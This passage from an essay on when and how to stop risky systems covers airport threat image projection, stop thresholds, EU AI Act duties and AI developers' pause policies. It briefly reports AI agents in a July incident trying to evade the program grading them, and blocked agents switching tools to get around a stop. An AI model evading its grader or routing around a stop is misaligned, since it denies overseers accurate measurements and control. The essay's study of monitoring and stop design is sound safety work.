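3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake item. If it didn't, someone searches the bag or tests it for explosives.
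4. If the screener misses the fake item, a message appears together with the image.
5. The system records the result. Screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to take extra training.

Another version shows screeners complete X-ray images of bags that were packed with threats beforehand. The system must hide the fact that no such bag entered the machine, and its library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice in 12 months. This version can also measure false alarms if the library includes bags known to be harmless. The version that alters X-ray images of passengers' bags can't do this reliably, because nobody knows beforehand what those bags contain.

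Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many a supervisor needs to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before the results have consequences for an individual. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 fake threats per screener, depending on the half-year.

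The number rose because screeners' scores rose. As the average hit rate passed 90%, scores had less room to differ, so the test became worse at telling screeners apart. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on fake threats also did better on real ones, with the odds of passing a covert test about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, lower than their hit rate on the fake ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener catches 90% of real threats.

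Part of the gap may come from poor fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. They judged that 34% contained visible flaws, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had placed the item among loose objects in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. If the fakes look unrealistic, screeners may learn to search for image flaws instead of weapons.

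### Does planting hazards improve detection?

Planted hazards might also counteract the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 people searched for letters that rarely appeared. They found 68.0% of the real targets in ordinary blocks and 75.6% in blocks with extra planted targets, and false alarms did not change significantly.

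The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. In another experiment, 160 people looked for either of two letters. When every planted target was the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted trials didn't improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. The evidence therefore supports using planted hazards to measure how often people miss hazards more strongly than it supports using them to reduce those misses.

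A company could use the same method for permission prompts by inserting dangerous commands that never run, much as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day, 3% of them planted, would see 100 planted commands in about seven working weeks. If the developer refused 80 of them, the estimated refusal rate would be 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

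The company could also test whether salience affects refusals by making half of the planted commands look alarming and half look routine, with equally harmful effects. A developer who refused 45 of 50 alarming commands but only 25 of 50 routine ones would be relying on appearances. This is the first clean test described at the start, carried out during ordinary work. The company would still learn little about kinds of danger that nobody had thought to plant.

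### Cheap and partial stops

Cheap stops, such as the five-second pause in futures trading and California's freeway-only restriction on Waymo, can have low thresholds, so nobody has to wait for a striking sign. But a partial stop usually prevents only part of the harm. As with the withdrawal of Fable 5, only that part counts, so if the share is e, the stop beats carrying on when

p > C / (C + e × L).

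Suppose an operator can slow a system down, which causes a loss of 0.05 if it proves needless and prevents half the harm. A full stop causes a loss of 1 and prevents all the harm, which would be a loss of 99. To minimize expected loss, the operator should slow the system when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1% and stop it when the probability exceeds about 1.9%. Without the option to slow down, the threshold for a full stop would be 1%. A first step with a small loss therefore lets the operator act sooner and makes a full stop necessary less often.

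The calculation fails if the stop doesn't contain the harm. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply. If an operator blocks one of the agent's tools, the agent may try another. If the model provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still run. No stop at any of these places can recall a message or payment already sent. People who design partial stops therefore need to test what keeps running afterwards.

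### Automatic stops and separate restarts

An automatic stop avoids delays from guilt, fear of blame or, as at Knight Capital, a search for the cause of the problem. The decision to restart should be separate because a small probability of serious harm can justify a stop, but a restart requires evidence that the cause is gone.

US trading halts usually end after a fixed time, which makes sense if buyers need a few minutes to return, but waiting doesn't fix faulty software. The restart rule for the invented fleet could require supervised drives until a new evidence score falls to the lower limit, then allow the vehicles back on a few roads before the rest. Someone who isn't responsible for the fleet's revenue should check the evidence.

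Fixing the known fault may not be enough if the system has others that nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when testing has made new kinds of failure sufficiently unlikely. A classic estimate by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing illustrates the idea: the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If ten kinds have each appeared once in 2,000 tests, that chance is about 0.5%.

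The paper's method calculates an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often testers check it. Testers stop when the bound falls below a limit they chose in advance. In its simplest form, the method assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same range of situations, so it offers little reassurance about a road crew with unfamiliar signs or an attacker who searches for weak points.

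Automatic stops can also cause harm. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. A robotaxi that stops suddenly on a freeway is dangerous too. Engineers have to choose and test a safe fallback for each situation, and make it hard for outsiders to trigger a stop on purpose.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains two relevant duties for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses and some AI built into products. One of them, Article 14(4)(e), requires the provider to let human overseers intervene in the system or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. The article doesn't specify when overseers should stop the system or what counts as a safe state.

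Article 26(5) requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend its use if the organisation has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article gives no rate, probability or test. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions, and that the organisation gets no independent means of discovering the risks.

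Neither duty applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, which could include the missing numbers.

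### Pause conditions at AI developers

Leading AI developers publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first framework came closest to a firm commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive argued unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Perez finds that it commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Anthropic also says it can still pause whenever it considers this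 appropriate.

| Framework or safeguard | Response | Measurable trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay development and deployment in two competitive scenarios | No, "as needed" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No, the company judges |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Halt further development at a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | Partly, an ability described in words |
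| OpenAI's training safeguards | Stop work automatically | Yes, monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet |

None of the three frameworks says when to halt a model that is already running, according to Perez.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, but continued other development. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training efforts by 18 August.

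In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. Evaluators can test for this ability, but the wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be.

OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which was consistent with the threshold rule because waiting for certainty would have been too slow. It was also responding to a silent hazard, an ability that showed up in evaluations before anyone misused it. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack alongside the evidence about Astra. The attack was vivid and highly informative, so we can't tell from this episode whether the evaluations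 alone would have led to the wider pause.

OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds for the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted summary from December, reports that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

### Three objections to fixed triggers

A fixed trigger covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of. A test that counts incursions would not detect a new fault that made cars drive too close to cyclists. The aviation rule for rejected takeoffs allows for unforeseen dangers, since pilots may stop after V1 if the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

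People can also game a trigger. If every software release resets the evidence score to zero, a company could release a trivial update whenever the score approached the limit, so the rule should reset the score only when the fleet passes. AI agents may interfere with the measurement too. Perez reports that the agents in the July incident tried to evade the program that graded them. The system that calculates a trigger should run where the AI can't alter its records.

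The last objection is that a fixed trigger ignores people's experience. If a rule had made the neonatal nurses Kahneman and Klein describe, or Allegheny County's hotline workers, wait until a number reached a threshold, it would have discarded good evidence.

### A protected right to stop, with a review

Written triggers should therefore set a minimum. They specify when someone must stop the system, but people who work with it may also stop it for other reasons. The best-known example is the andon cord on Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, which lights a signal and summons a team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, and it doesn't stop if the leader has solved the problem by then.

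A pull on the cord is first a request for a second opinion, so a worker can act on unease without proving that anything is wrong. If nobody responds in time, the line stops by default. A control room or an AI company could copy both features.

The usual evidence that letting workers stop the line improves quality comes from a car plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. It reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, with many of the same workers, who could now stop the line. Quality improved greatly. But Toyota also changed the training, the organisation of work and the way managers treated workers, so nobody can say how much the power to stop the line contributed. Factories are also an easier case than AI systems, because a team leader can often see within a minute whether a part fits, while someone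 who stops an AI system may never find out whether the stop was necessary.

Reviewers have to supply that feedback, for instance through counterfactual replay or a test in an isolated copy of the system. They should record what the person noticed before they learn the outcome, and turn recurring cues into written triggers. They should also examine a random sample of moments when nobody stopped the system, because reviewing only the stops would not reveal the hazards people missed.

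Reviewers should judge the whole record and not punish people for individual needless stops, which will be common when the threshold is low. If they examine 300 discretionary stops and find no real hazard in any of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the hazard rate, and they have good reason to ask for stronger evidence before the next stop. After 30 such stops, the upper bound is still about 10%, so it is too early to tell anyone to stop less often.
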